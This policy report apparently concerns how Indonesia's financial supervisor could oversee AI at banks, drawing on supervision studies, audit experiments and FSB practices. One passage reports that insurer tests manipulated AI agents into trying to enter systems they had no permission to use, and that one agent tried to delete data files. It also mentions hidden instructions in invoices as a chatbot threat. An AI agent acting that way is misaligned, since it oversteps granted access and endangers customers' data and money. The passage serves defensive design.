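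Guidance also helps people who already want better controls. An internal auditor who wants the bank to retest the assistant after every update is harder to overrule when she can cite OJK. A customer who lost money to a faulty chatbot could use the same text in court as evidence of what a careful bank would have done. After a failure, OJK could punish the bank under a binding rule on risk management and cite the guidance to explain what good risk management meant.

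Banks may also read guidance as a list of questions examiners will later ask. If they prepare honest answers, much of the improvement happens before any examination.

### Why it might not

A bank can write an AI policy in a week, but testing its AI assistant every month takes staff and money. An examiner who reads only documents can't tell a bank that runs the tests from one that only wrote the policy. The bank that skips the tests saves money and can launch its product sooner, which puts the careful bank at a disadvantage. Banks that ignore guidance altogether probably have the worst systems.

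Without audits, a supervisor may mistake a lack of reported failures for safety. If OJK hears of few AI failures after publishing its guidance, it may conclude that banks are following the guidance. But it would hear of just as few if banks weren't looking for failures.

Both arguments fit into one inequality. Let *c* be the cost of a control, *b* what the control saves the bank, *p* the chance that the supervisor discovers the control is missing, and *F* what that discovery would cost the bank. A bank that cares only about money builds the control if

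*c* < *b* + *pF*

Guidance can lower the cost of compliance, *c*, by showing a bank what to do, and raise the penalty for violations, *F*, by making excuses harder. It can also raise the bank's estimate of the probability of being caught, *p*, at least for a while. But if banks learn that nobody checks, *p* falls to nearly zero and even a large *F* has little effect.

Suppose monitoring the loan assistant for bias costs a bank Rp600 million a year and saves it Rp100 million by finding good borrowers whom the assistant wrongly refused. If an examiner's discovery that the bank wasn't monitoring would cost it Rp2 billion in repairs and delayed products, monitoring pays only when the chance of discovery is above (600 − 100)/2,000, or 25%. Two AI specialists who reviewed 25 of OJK's 93 banks a year, chosen at random, would just exceed that, at 27%. If they also had to retest after three model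 changes a year, they would reach nine banks, or about 10%, and the bank would save money by not monitoring. By contrast, a bank would have reason to adopt fraud screening that costs Rp5 billion and prevents Rp20 billion of its own losses even if no examiner checked.

The two cases predict different things in situations that researchers have been able to observe.

| Situation | If written rules work by themselves | If they need checking |
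|---|---|---|
| Supervisors leave and the rules stay | Little changes | Firms take more risk, and their reports still look healthy |
| Inspectors arrive and the rules stay | They find little | Firms admit problems they had hidden |
| Firms choose and pay their own auditors | Reports are mostly accurate | Reports flatter the firm |
| The authority barely enforces a duty | Most firms comply anyway | Many don't, and the authority's records show few breaches |

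Most of this evidence concerns binding rules. If firms neglect binding rules that nobody checks, a supervisor has little reason to expect better compliance with guidance, which has less force. But a bank that faces no penalty also has less reason to lie, so its answers about AI may be more honest than its answers about bad loans.

### American thrifts that lost their supervisors

Until 1983 an office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in five southern states. Thrifts took deposits and mostly made home loans. In September 1983 the office moved to Dallas at short notice, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. Only two of the 11 who stayed worked in the field, and they split almost 500 thrifts, about 250 each. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled at most three.

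The move had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts, and federally chartered thrifts in other districts followed the same rules with their supervisors still in place. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) could therefore compare the two groups before and after the move, with the same difference-in-differences method as the Brazilian study. It measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property, land development and similar investments.

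That share rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the affected district than elsewhere, and the gap had passed seven points by the end of 1985. Thrifts' capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets at the time, so losing half the value of those extra investments would have wiped out a typical thrift's capital. The affected thrifts also grew 15–21% faster.

These thrifts' reported capital rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of assets relative to other thrifts, but only because managers used accounting devices, such as counting goodwill and deferred losses toward capital. Without those items, capital fell by about one point. A supervisor who read only the reported ratio would have thought the thrifts were getting safer.

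At the beginning of 1986 the other districts agreed to lend 250 staff for six weeks of inspections. Many thrifts had not had a full examination for two or three years. The extra risk-taking stopped when the borrowed staff arrived, although they knew nothing about these thrifts beforehand. Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the two years of neglect led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund some $5.4 billion.

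The energy boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana in those years does not seem to fully explain the extra risk, because thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri. Commercial banks in the same district, which resembled the thrifts in size and lending but had a different supervisor, showed no such change. The effect was as strong among thrifts with more capital as among those with less, so it is unlikely that only desperate lenders were gambling.

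The case resembles AI supervision because the district lost the people who could tell a thrift that something lawful was unwise, and guidance on AI is mostly advice of that kind. Congress had only recently allowed thrifts to make many of these investments, so they were mostly legal, and few managers had experience with them. Separate examiners still checked the books for technical breaches of the rules, though less often, and they had no authority to ask for corrections.

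The effect on AI in Indonesian banks should still be smaller than it was at the thrifts. OJK's examiners continue to visit banks about loans and liquidity, so a banker who neglects AI controls can't be sure of being left alone. The thrifts also had government-insured deposits, which let them grow quickly without depositors asking questions. But the thrifts' risky loans appeared in their regular reports, while most of the banks' AI systems don't appear in any report.

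### What inspectors found in Portugal and Italy

Banks in trouble sometimes lend more money to a firm that can't repay, because letting it default would force them to admit a loss. Economists call such borrowers zombie firms. In 2012 and 2013, during Portugal's bailout, inspectors reviewed individual loan files at the country's eight largest banking groups. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2022) studies what the banks did next.

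The study simultaneously compared the same firm's loans from inspected and uninspected banks, the same bank's loans to zombie and healthy firms, and lending before and after the inspection. Inspection made a bank about four percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie firm, a drop of roughly a fifth from the usual chance of about 20%. The inspectors made banks set aside more money for losses, €861 million in the 2012 round alone, but didn't tell them to stop lending to anyone. After that, the banks had less reason to keep the zombie firms alive.

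Bonfim and colleagues cite earlier research which found that higher capital requirements alone didn't reduce zombie lending in Portugal and gave banks a stronger motive to hide losses. A supervisor who responds to weak AI controls by writing stricter expectations could get a similar result, with banks classifying fewer of their systems as AI.

Portuguese banks cut zombie lending only in the sectors that the 2012 inspection covered, which were construction, property and closely related businesses. In Brazil, by contrast, lenders became stricter with weak borrowers even though very few of the supervisors' warnings concerned loans. This may be because Portuguese banks knew exactly which loans the inspectors had covered, while Brazilian banks had to guess what the software could detect. OJK can't assume that examining a bank's chatbot will also lead the bank to fix its loan assistant, and it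 would be wise not to tell banks too precisely which systems it plans to examine.

Inspections like Portugal's are expensive. In the two rounds, 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors spent 153,000 hours, at a cost of perhaps €10 million. They examined the loans of 5,062 firms, counting a firm twice if both rounds covered it, and spent about 30 hours on each.

The eight Portuguese banks were chosen for their size, so they differed from the others from the start. An Italian comparison is cleaner. Each year the Bank of Italy lists mutual banks (small local lenders) that are eligible for inspection, and a computer program picks some of them in a way that has little to do with their finances. The inspectors arrive unannounced. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) compared the banks the program picked with eligible banks it did not pick.

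Inspected Italian banks raised their stock of bad loans by about 3.6% and their provisions by 3.8%, all within the first quarter after the inspection. They already had to report on their lending every month, so they had been leaving bad loans out of those reports. Total lending fell by about 2.3% and recovered after seven quarters. The whole fall came from firms whose loans the banks reclassified as bad after the inspection, while healthier firms got more credit.

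The changes inside the banks are the most relevant to AI. After an inspection, board members of Italian banks were more likely to leave, and the banks hired more staff for supervision and control. OJK seeks changes of this type in its guidance, including directors who understand AI and people to monitor it. But the Italian inspectors could impose fines, force banks to reclassify loans and even propose a takeover, so these results are weak evidence of what inspectors with no powers could achieve.

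Neither study fully applies to the loan assistant. A hidden bad loan has a measurable loss, which the bank must record in its accounts once an inspector finds it. A wrong refusal leaves no such loss, so OJK would have to impose a consequence, for example by making the bank reopen refused applications. Surprise checks, however, work even better for AI than for loan files, because a bank can tidy its files the week before an announced visit but can't prepare for a test account that looks like any other customer's.

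### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

OJK has few specialists, so banks' internal auditors, or outside auditors the banks hire, will do most of the checking. Evidence from India shows what can happen when a firm hires its own inspector.

The state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the regulator. The formal safeguards are strong. Auditors must be certified, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, which suggests that many auditors never took all the measurements.

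Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. They left about half under the old system. For the other half, they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
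- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The same audit firms reported more truthfully at plants under the reform than at other plants, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

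The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between plants), and the dirtiest plants cut the most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closure, for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Without those penalties, truthful audits might have improved the data but not reduced pollution.

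Rechecking a fifth of the readings was enough because auditors couldn't predict which fifth. If an auditor falsifies the results at ten plants and each has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that none is rechecked is 0.8¹⁰, about 11%. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much rechecking would achieve if plants still chose their auditors. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without rechecks, for instance, would leave room for side payments.

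OJK's arrangement for AI audits looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one, because the bank chooses and pays any outside auditor. Accountants who audit banks may have more reputation to lose than a small pollution-testing firm. But a lenient AI auditor can mislead without reporting a false number, for example by choosing 50 easy test cases and reporting the results accurately. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, so Gujarat's auditors had to report a false number to make a plant look cleaner than it was.

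### When more inspections did little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment with the Gujarat regulator. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, but those plants complied only slightly more than the others, so simply calling for more audits seems naive.

The extra visits mostly went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and visited those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Random visits found fewer extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues used simulations from a model fitted to the experiment to estimate that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as random ones. That estimate depends on the model being right. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted,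 and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

This is consistent with the American results, because the thrifts went from almost no supervision to intensive inspection, while the Gujarat plants already had some inspections and received more. If a supervisor is starting from nothing, as most are with AI, its first few visits should matter more than later ones, provided they go to the right banks.

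Suppose ten of the 93 banks run a chatbot that can move money. If OJK reviewed 25 banks chosen at random, it would reach about three of those ten on average. With a reliable list of banks that run such chatbots, it could review all ten and have 15 reviews left over. It has no such list now, so it would be choosing with only partial knowledge of which banks run them. Even with a list, it should pick a few banks at random, because otherwise a bank could avoid review by leaving its chatbot off the list.

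### New York's rule on hiring algorithms

New York City has something close to an AI audit rule with little enforcement. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

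The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. It is also unclear whether the audit should cover only the software or the whole hiring decision.

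Few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 in the first six months, in a city with a huge number of employers. The count is low partly because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer that has a person glance at the software's ranking can persuade itself that the software didn't make the decision. The compliance rate can't be calculated from this count, because some employers may have stopped using the tools and others never used them.

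The New York State Comptroller later audited how the city enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurate its reviews were, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

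The 17 were potential breaches, and some might not survive a legal challenge. Thirty-two companies are also too few to extrapolate the rate to the whole city. But the gap between one and 17 is what the pessimists predict. The department had looked at these companies, and its records suggested that nearly all of them complied.

The penalties also gave employers little reason to worry. They start at $500 for a first violation and rise for later ones, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). If an audit costs $10,000, an employer that expects to be caught once saves money by skipping it. OJK can impose much heavier penalties on banks that break its binding rules. It also has a complete list of the banks it supervises, whereas New York's department has to find out who uses hiring software. But like New York, OJK relies on firms to decide which of their systems are covered.

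None of this shows whether hiring in New York became more or less fair. The Comptroller checked whether employers and the department did what the law required, and an employer could publish a fully compliant audit summary and keep using a biased tool.

### What firms do about bias without being checked

Cambridge found that about two-thirds of firms don't monitor their AI for bias, but some of these may have nothing to monitor because they use AI only to write software, not to make decisions about customers. However, 54% of firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk. If the same firms answered both questions, at least a fifth of them were doing so without monitoring for bias, because the two groups must overlap by about 21 percentage points (54 + 67 − 100). The true share could be much higher.

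The survey can't show whether guidance made a difference, because it covered firms in many countries, with and without guidance, at a single point in time, but its results fit the inequality. Firms lose money to fraud, and 57% were at least piloting AI to detect it. When a lender wrongly refuses someone, the applicant bears most of the loss, and most firms aren't checking for such errors. Firms' worries follow the same pattern. Only 37% were concerned about being unable to explain their models, while 79% of regulators called explainability critical or important to their objectives.

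### Where guidance alone should work

Guidance should be enough when the bank pays for a failure and the main obstacle is not knowing what to do. A small bank that has never set a transfer limit for a chatbot would probably welcome OJK's advice, because it has to repay customers when the chatbot sends money to the wrong person. It also helps if the injured person notices. A customer who loses Rp2 million will complain the same day, but the batik seller may never learn that a model was involved in her refusal.

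The expectations below apply these conditions to the main controls for AI in banks. They are judgements drawn from the studies and the inequality, and nobody has tested them individually.

| Control | Who loses if it is missing | Would they notice? | Is guidance alone likely to work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer limits on a chatbot | The bank, which repays customers | Yes, within days | Yes, at most banks |
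| Fraud screening | The bank and its customers | Yes | Yes |
| Retesting after a model update | The bank and its customers | Only if errors are obvious | Partly |
| A tested backup provider | The bank, and everyone who relies on payments | Only in an outage | Partly |
| Monitoring loans for bias | Refused applicants | Rarely | No |
| Avoiding the same model as other lenders | Borrowers and other banks | No | No |

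Even in the favourable rows, guidance works only if banks have some belief that the supervisor will follow up. In Brazil, banks' response to a warning had faded after 15 to 18 months, even though each warning was addressed to one bank about its own figures. OJK launched its guidance in April 2025, so any nervousness it caused may already have worn off at banks that have heard nothing since.

OJK could test this at modest cost. It could choose half of the 93 banks at random and tell them that in six months an examiner will compare their AI inventory with their payments to suppliers. The other half would have only the guidance. After six months, OJK would make the same comparison at all 93. With only 93 banks, if half of those with only the guidance had accurate inventories, the warning would have to raise the share to nearly 80% for the experiment to detect it reliably. A smaller difference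 would leave the question open, but OJK would still have 93 inventories that it had checked itself.

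## Which tasks could be shared, bought or made simpler?

Guidance alone probably won't make banks monitor their loan decisions for bias, so supervisors have to check some things themselves. OJK would need at least eight AI specialists for its commercial banks alone, and many emerging-market authorities can't hire that many. They could manage with fewer by sharing work with other authorities, paying someone else to do it, or writing rules that leave less to check.

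### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body, proposed 12 practices for financial firms that use AI in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The Board took comments until 22 July and published the final version on 15 October. The final version added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

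The last column of the table lists decisions that the practices leave to national supervisors.

| Practice | What the firm should do | What the supervisor still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic direction | Fit AI to the firm's strategy and appetite for risk | Which uses no board may approve |
| Governance | Name who is responsible for what | Whom to hold to account after a failure |
| Risk management | Add AI to existing risk controls and record each use | Whether firms must submit the records |
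| Adaptability | Update skills and controls as AI changes | How soon is soon enough |
| Risk assessment | Rank uses by importance and risk, before and after launch | What counts as high risk |
| Selection | Choose a model that suits the need and the risk | When to insist on a simpler model |
| Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete and secure | What to accept when the firm can't see the training data |
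| Explainability | Understand the output, or add other safeguards | What a refused customer must learn |
| Performance | Test and monitor each use | What error rate is too high |
| Human oversight | Match supervision by people to the risk | Which actions need a person's approval |
| Cybersecurity | Include AI attacks in tests and share information | Which incidents firms must report |
| Third-party risk | Check providers and plan for losing them | What to do when many firms share one |

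A bank that followed all 12 would be well run, but they give an examiner little help. South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority, which oversees thousands of firms with a small team, told the Board in its *Response to Consultation*, "There is nothing here for supervisors." It asked for a companion guide on what to look for and where to look first, and for a short list of practices that no firm could skip because it was small. It warned that a flexible framework can become voluntary in practice if supervisors don't check.

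The Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators in developing countries, had the opposite worry in its *Response to Consultation*. It had seen national supervisors and assessors apply non-binding international advice as if it were a rule, so it asked the Board to state clearly that the Board's list was not a de facto standard. The two requests are compatible, because an authority could make three or four practices compulsory and leave the rest as advice.

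The Financial Stability Board (2026) listed those who commented on its report, and most are firms, vendors and trade associations. The only financial supervisors on the list are the South African regulator and the Bank of Russia, though members of the Board, which include Indonesia, had less need to comment on their own report. About 70 other jurisdictions deal with the Board through six regional groups (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The Board also said that it had not designed the practices in the report for the latest risks from frontier models (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

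Securities regulators have something closer to what South Africa wanted. IOSCO published an AI toolkit for supervisors in May 2026, according to the *GFMA Comment on the Financial Stability Board's Consultation Report* (2026) from the Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and investment firms.

### Sharing the work

Supervisors can easily share test cases, because a hidden instruction in an invoice poses much the same threat in Jakarta as in Nairobi. Building a good set of chatbot and loan tests might take one authority 250 specialist days. If five authorities set up a regional centre and split the work, each would spend 50 days on it, plus perhaps 20 on coordination.

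No group of emerging-market supervisors seems to run such a centre, but the Financial Stability Board describes schemes that do some of the same work. Since 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority has given banks a place to try generative AI with supervisory advice, technical help and computing power. In Britain, firms and authorities keep a joint library of emergency scenarios for firms to rehearse. In one scenario, added in 2026, a criminal uses AI agents to create false staff accounts at a bank, then steals data and money through those accounts.

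Authorities could share the software and the attack cases, and each could run them at home, since customer data shouldn't cross borders to a regional centre. Products and languages also differ, so Indonesia would still have to write its own loan files. It could share some language work with Malaysia, but a test in Malay would miss a model's mistakes in Javanese.

Joint audits could help supervisors learn how a model was built and changed. If auditing one provider cost Rp4 billion, no mid-sized bank would pay for it alone, but 40 banks could split the cost at Rp100 million each. The Board suggests joint audits as an option, and a group of European banks and insurers has sent joint teams to large cloud companies. An AI laboratory could still refuse, but it has more reason to accept one joint visit than 40 separate ones.

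Relying on a foreign supervisor's findings takes even less staff time, perhaps 30 specialist days a year for OJK. OJK would also have to agree to keep what it learned confidential. Supervisors of international banks already exchange information this way, and the Alliance for Financial Inclusion wants supervisors to cooperate over AI providers that many countries use.

However, the foreign supervisor may not have checked. *Response to Consultation*, by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says American bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance on model risk in April 2026. The EU and UK regimes for critical providers don't yet cover the specialist AI laboratories. Government AI institutes do test the newest models, but mainly for dangers such as cyberattack. OJK would learn more from their results about a chatbot's resistance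 to manipulation than about unfair refusals, so it would have to test for unfair refusals itself.

Shared incident reports would help supervisors notice faults and changes in models that many banks use. Suppose a bad update makes a model pick wrong payees, and each of nine banks has an independent 20% chance of noticing within a week. If all nine report what they find to OJK, it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.8⁹) of learning about the fault that week. OJK could then warn the other banks the same day.

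Financial firms already exchange reports of cyberattacks through dedicated centres. The Global Financial Markets Association suggests modelling AI incident reports on FIRE, the Financial Stability Board's 2025 common format for reporting operational incidents. It also warns that national laws limit what information can cross borders and that firms already face overlapping reporting duties. A one-page form that gave the model version, the fault and the fix, but named no banks or customers, would avoid most of the legal problems. One specialist could run the scheme part-time if OJK treated honest reports with the tolerance India's committee recommended.

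### Buying help

Licensed outside auditors could judge banks' controls and run tests. If an audit took 25 days, the same as OJK's own review, and auditors charged Rp10 million a day, it would cost Rp250 million per bank. Auditing all 93 banks every year would cost about Rp23 billion, nearly four times the salaries of ten specialists, but the banks would pay it.

OJK could copy Gujarat's reform to keep the auditors honest, assigning them at random from its register, paying them from a common pool and repeating a fifth of their tests. Rechecking 19 of the 93 banks at seven days each would take about 130 specialist days. Indonesia may not have enough competent auditors for all 93, so OJK could begin with the banks whose chatbots move money.

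Auditors can find a problem but can't make a company fix it. Better Markets describes an independent monitor who examined a large American AI lending platform over several years and found "statistically and practically significant" differences in approval rates for Black applicants. The company declined to adopt an available model that was less discriminatory. An authority that hires auditors still needs lawyers who can act on their reports.

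Consultants are better suited to projects with a clear end, such as building a database for the register or the software that runs the tests. Technology companies built prototypes for the Philippine and Mexican authorities in much the same way. The usual complaint is that consultants take their knowledge with them when they leave, and may also be advising the banks. OJK could insist on owning the code and the test cases, put one of its specialists on the team, and exclude firms that recently sold AI to the banks they would test.

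AI tools could save examiners time on documents and tests, as Brazil's AXIS does with auditors' reports. The Board's *Sound Practices* describes a mid-sized bank that used generative AI to draft credit proposals. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) reports that the AI cut the time for a first draft from over a day to 15 minutes but extracted financial data with only about 80% accuracy. At that accuracy, if an examiner used AI to pull 20 facts from a bank's contract, about four would be wrong. Even at 99% accuracy, there would be an 18% chance of at least one mistake. An examiner's tool should therefore show the page each fact came from, so the examiner can check the important ones.

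Using AI to write test cases is safer than using it to grade a chatbot's answers. A tool can produce 500 ways of asking the chatbot to send money to a sister, and a person can throw out the bad ones. A grading tool that runs on the same foundation model as the bank's chatbot may misread a Javanese message in the same way and mark a wrong answer as correct. An outage of that model would also stop the chatbot and the grading tool at once. OJK could reduce both risks by running a downloaded model from a different developer and having a person regrade a sample of answers in every test.

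### Making the job smaller

Supervisors could use a compulsory register to see where firms use AI. Large banks have special software for recording their AI uses, but the Financial Stability Board found some banks with fewer uses managing with spreadsheets. If each of the 93 banks listed 15 uses, OJK would have about 1,400 rows, which one person could sort in an afternoon.

An AI register is hard to keep complete. Better Markets expects this to get harder as AI spreads into ordinary software, and the Financial Sector Conduct Authority points out that staff also use AI tools without telling anyone. OJK could limit the register to uses that move money, affect decisions about customers, or screen for fraud and money laundering. A bank could then leave out a tool that edits emails, but OJK could punish it for leaving out a loan assistant.

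Limiting what an agent may do without human approval is an inexpensive way to cap losses in advance, and a supervisor can do it without understanding the model. The Board suggests requiring human approval or a second authorisation for transactions above a set value, and keeping agents from operating payment systems directly. If a chatbot handles 100,000 transfers a day, misdirects one in 1,000, and runs for three days before anyone notices, it makes 300 bad transfers. A limit of Rp1 million per transfer would cap the loss at Rp300 million, while a limit of Rp20 million would allow it to reach Rp6 billion.

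The bank has to enforce the limit in software that the agent can't change. In tests at a large life insurer, people manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT. Telling an agent in its prompt not to exceed Rp1 million would be little protection against that kind of manipulation.

Better Markets would go further and presume against full autonomy for any agent that handles customers' money, unless the firm can justify it. The Global Financial Markets Association objects to language that could require human oversight for every use, arguing that manual checks on low-risk work add little and that automated monitoring can do the job better. One rule can accommodate both positions by letting the chatbot pay a regular electricity bill on its own but requiring it to ask the customer to confirm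 the recipient's name before it sends money to a new account.

If a bank has a tested fallback, OJK can order it to stop using a faulty model. Without one, OJK would hesitate, because the order might also stop payments. Indonesian rules already require exit plans, and OJK could send an examiner to watch a bank switch its AI off for two hours on an ordinary weekday. An observed drill might take four specialist days, including preparation.

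The Global Financial Markets Association argues that firms may be unable to replace some AI systems, and that dependence on a few providers is a problem for the whole financial system rather than for each firm. Its point about concentration is fair, but a fallback doesn't have to be as good as the original. A bank that loses its chatbot can let customers make transfers through its ordinary app, unless the bank itself has removed that app.

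Supervisors can also partly replace testing by judging AI on its results. Banks would report refusals by district, complaints and money lost, and OJK would look for unusual figures. This can reveal faults that lenders missed. Better Markets reports that American examiners found disparities in AI-scored credit that card companies and car lenders had no systems to detect. In July 2025 a student-loan company paid $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general over a model that used the default rates of applicants' colleges, which counted against Black and Hispanic applicants.

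A high refusal rate in Papua doesn't prove unfairness, because incomes there may be lower. OJK could also use its credit register to compare default rates among approved borrowers. If 3% of those from Papua default and 6% of those from Java do, the bank may be holding Papuans to a stricter standard. This is still only a clue, because a few very safe borrowers can pull the average down, so OJK would follow up with paired applications. Outcomes also become known too late to prevent the first harm, so checking them suits small loans better than a chatbot that can empty accounts.

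The bluntest option is to ban uses that nobody can check. The Board suggests that firms themselves consider prohibiting some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Freas and colleagues describe a large bank that postponed a machine-learning trading model because it didn't consistently beat the old one and was harder to evaluate.

OJK could define a use as checkable if the bank keeps its logs, can rerun past decisions and lets examiners open test accounts. A loan assistant on a rented model would usually pass, but a debt-collection agent would fail if its vendor refused to let anyone test it. The Global Financial Markets Association doesn't want explainability to become a general limit on models that perform well. Banning uncheckable uses would not create such a limit, because a bank could still use a model that nobody can explain as long as examiners could test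 what it does. The ban on the debt-collection agent would also end as soon as its vendor allowed testing.

### What stricter rules would cost customers

A rule that delays bad AI lending systems can also delay good ones. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion cites a non-bank lender that used AI credit scoring to lend about $180 million without collateral to nearly 400,000 small businesses, or about $450 each. If that lending was spread evenly over two years, a three-month wait for approval would have delayed roughly $22 million in loans to about 50,000 businesses.

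Those figures don't show how many borrowers could afford the loans, or how many would have found credit elsewhere. Better Markets warns that instant approval makes it easy to lend too much to people who are least able to absorb the debt. In the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's 2026 survey of its members, 36% saw more opportunities than risks for financial inclusion, 3% saw more risks, and most of the others withheld judgement. All the survey's percentages fit a sample of 33 authorities, so the 3% was probably one authority.

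The best way to limit the harm from both errors is to check some products before launch and others after. A lender offering $450 loans could register its AI and start lending at once, as long as it reported refusals and defaults every month. OJK would test an AI agent with access to customers' savings before launch, because a mistake could cost customers money they already have.

AI can still be useful when people review its work. Freas and colleagues describe a bank whose AI agents monitor more than 80 million signals a day and propose new rules for catching fraud. People review each rule before the bank uses it. The system now produces 75% of the bank's card-fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20%.

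### Can an authority skip the older systems?

CGAP argues that the speed of AI adoption in finance gives emerging-market authorities a reason and an opportunity to use AI for supervision. A stronger version of the argument is that authorities with few staff could skip the reporting systems that richer countries spent years building. Modern AI can read scanned letters, emailed tables and complaints in several languages, so an authority that still works in Excel might not need to require every bank to use the same template first.

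AI would be useful for sorting complaints, where an error sends a letter to the wrong desk and somebody sends it back. Errors in bank figures are harder to spot. If 93 banks each email 100 figures a month and the AI reads 99% correctly, 93 figures will be wrong each month, and nobody will know which. A traditional reporting system rejects a form whose parts don't add up to the total. An authority that drops the rigid template still needs those checks, as well as one fixed name for each bank and AI system. In the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's survey, 64% of authorities named data quality or availability as a constraint on adopting AI, and an AI tool alone won't fix that.

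### Ten specialists for two years

If an authority the size of OJK had ten AI specialists working 150 days each, it would have 1,500 specialist days a year. At the pay assumed earlier, about Rp52 million a month, they would cost Rp6.25 billion a year. The plan below covers the 93 commercial banks. The day counts are estimates and assume that the authority builds its own tests.

| Work | Days in year 1 | Days in year 2 | Staff cost over two years |
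|---|---|---|---|
| Know where AI is used | 120 | 60 | Rp0.8 billion |
| Judge the firm's controls | 215 | 225 | Rp1.8 billion |
| Test what the system does | 495 | 635 | Rp4.7 billion |
| Learn how the model was built and changed | 110 | 110 | Rp0.9 billion |
| Compel correction | 140 | 110 | Rp1.0 billion |
| Set up AI tools for examiners | 100 | 50 | Rp0.6 billion |
| Respond to unplanned incidents | 170 | 160 | Rp1.4 billion |
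| Time lost when specialists leave | 150 | 150 | Rp1.3 billion |
| **Total** | **1,500** | **1,500** | **Rp12.5 billion** |

The register of where banks use AI comes first, because the authority needs it to choose which banks to review. It could ask banks for lists of their AI uses under its existing powers while it drafts a binding rule, and have the lists within six months. Examiners would compare each list with the bank's payments to suppliers, which takes about a day per bank. In the second year the specialists would update the register and read the monthly figures on refusals, complaints and losses. They would still miss some AI built into ordinary software.

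*Judge the firm's controls.* The specialists would train 60 examiners, then review 25 banks with them in the first year and 35 in the second. The first 25 would be ten banks whose chatbots can move money (if there are that many), ten large lenders and five banks chosen at random. Each review would cover one application and take five days of specialists' time for this task. After two years, 33 banks would have had no review, and most applications at the other 60 would still be unexamined.

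*Testing what the system does.* Building the test cases would take 250 days. If four other authorities shared that work, the time saved would be enough for about 15 more reviews. Each review includes seven days for tests and logs. The specialists would repeat the tests on the ten chatbots after one model change in the first year and three in the second. They wouldn't repeat them after model changes at the other 50 banks. In the second year they would also spend 100 days on paired loan applications at ten lenders with suspicious results.

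To learn how models were built and changed, the authority would spend 40 days a year running automatic checks for model changes, 40 organising a joint audit or a common set of questions for providers, and 30 talking to foreign supervisors. It would learn when many of the models changed, but seldom why, and little about their training data.

*Compel correction.* In the first year, the specialists would help lawyers write three binding rules, covering the register, limits for agents, and fallbacks. They would also watch ten banks a year switch off their AI. In the second year, they would explain the technical evidence in cases against banks that had not fixed faults. The rules would not let the authority order a foreign provider to change its model.

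The plan also needs about 600 examiner days a year, or four full-time examiners from the existing staff. Outside costs might add Rp7 billion over two years, made up of Rp3 billion for consultants, Rp2.5 billion for computing and the register's database, and Rp1.5 billion for travel, test accounts and native speakers to write letters. The total is Rp19.5 billion, or about $1.1 million. If the authority had to double its specialists' pay to keep them, the total would be Rp32 billion.

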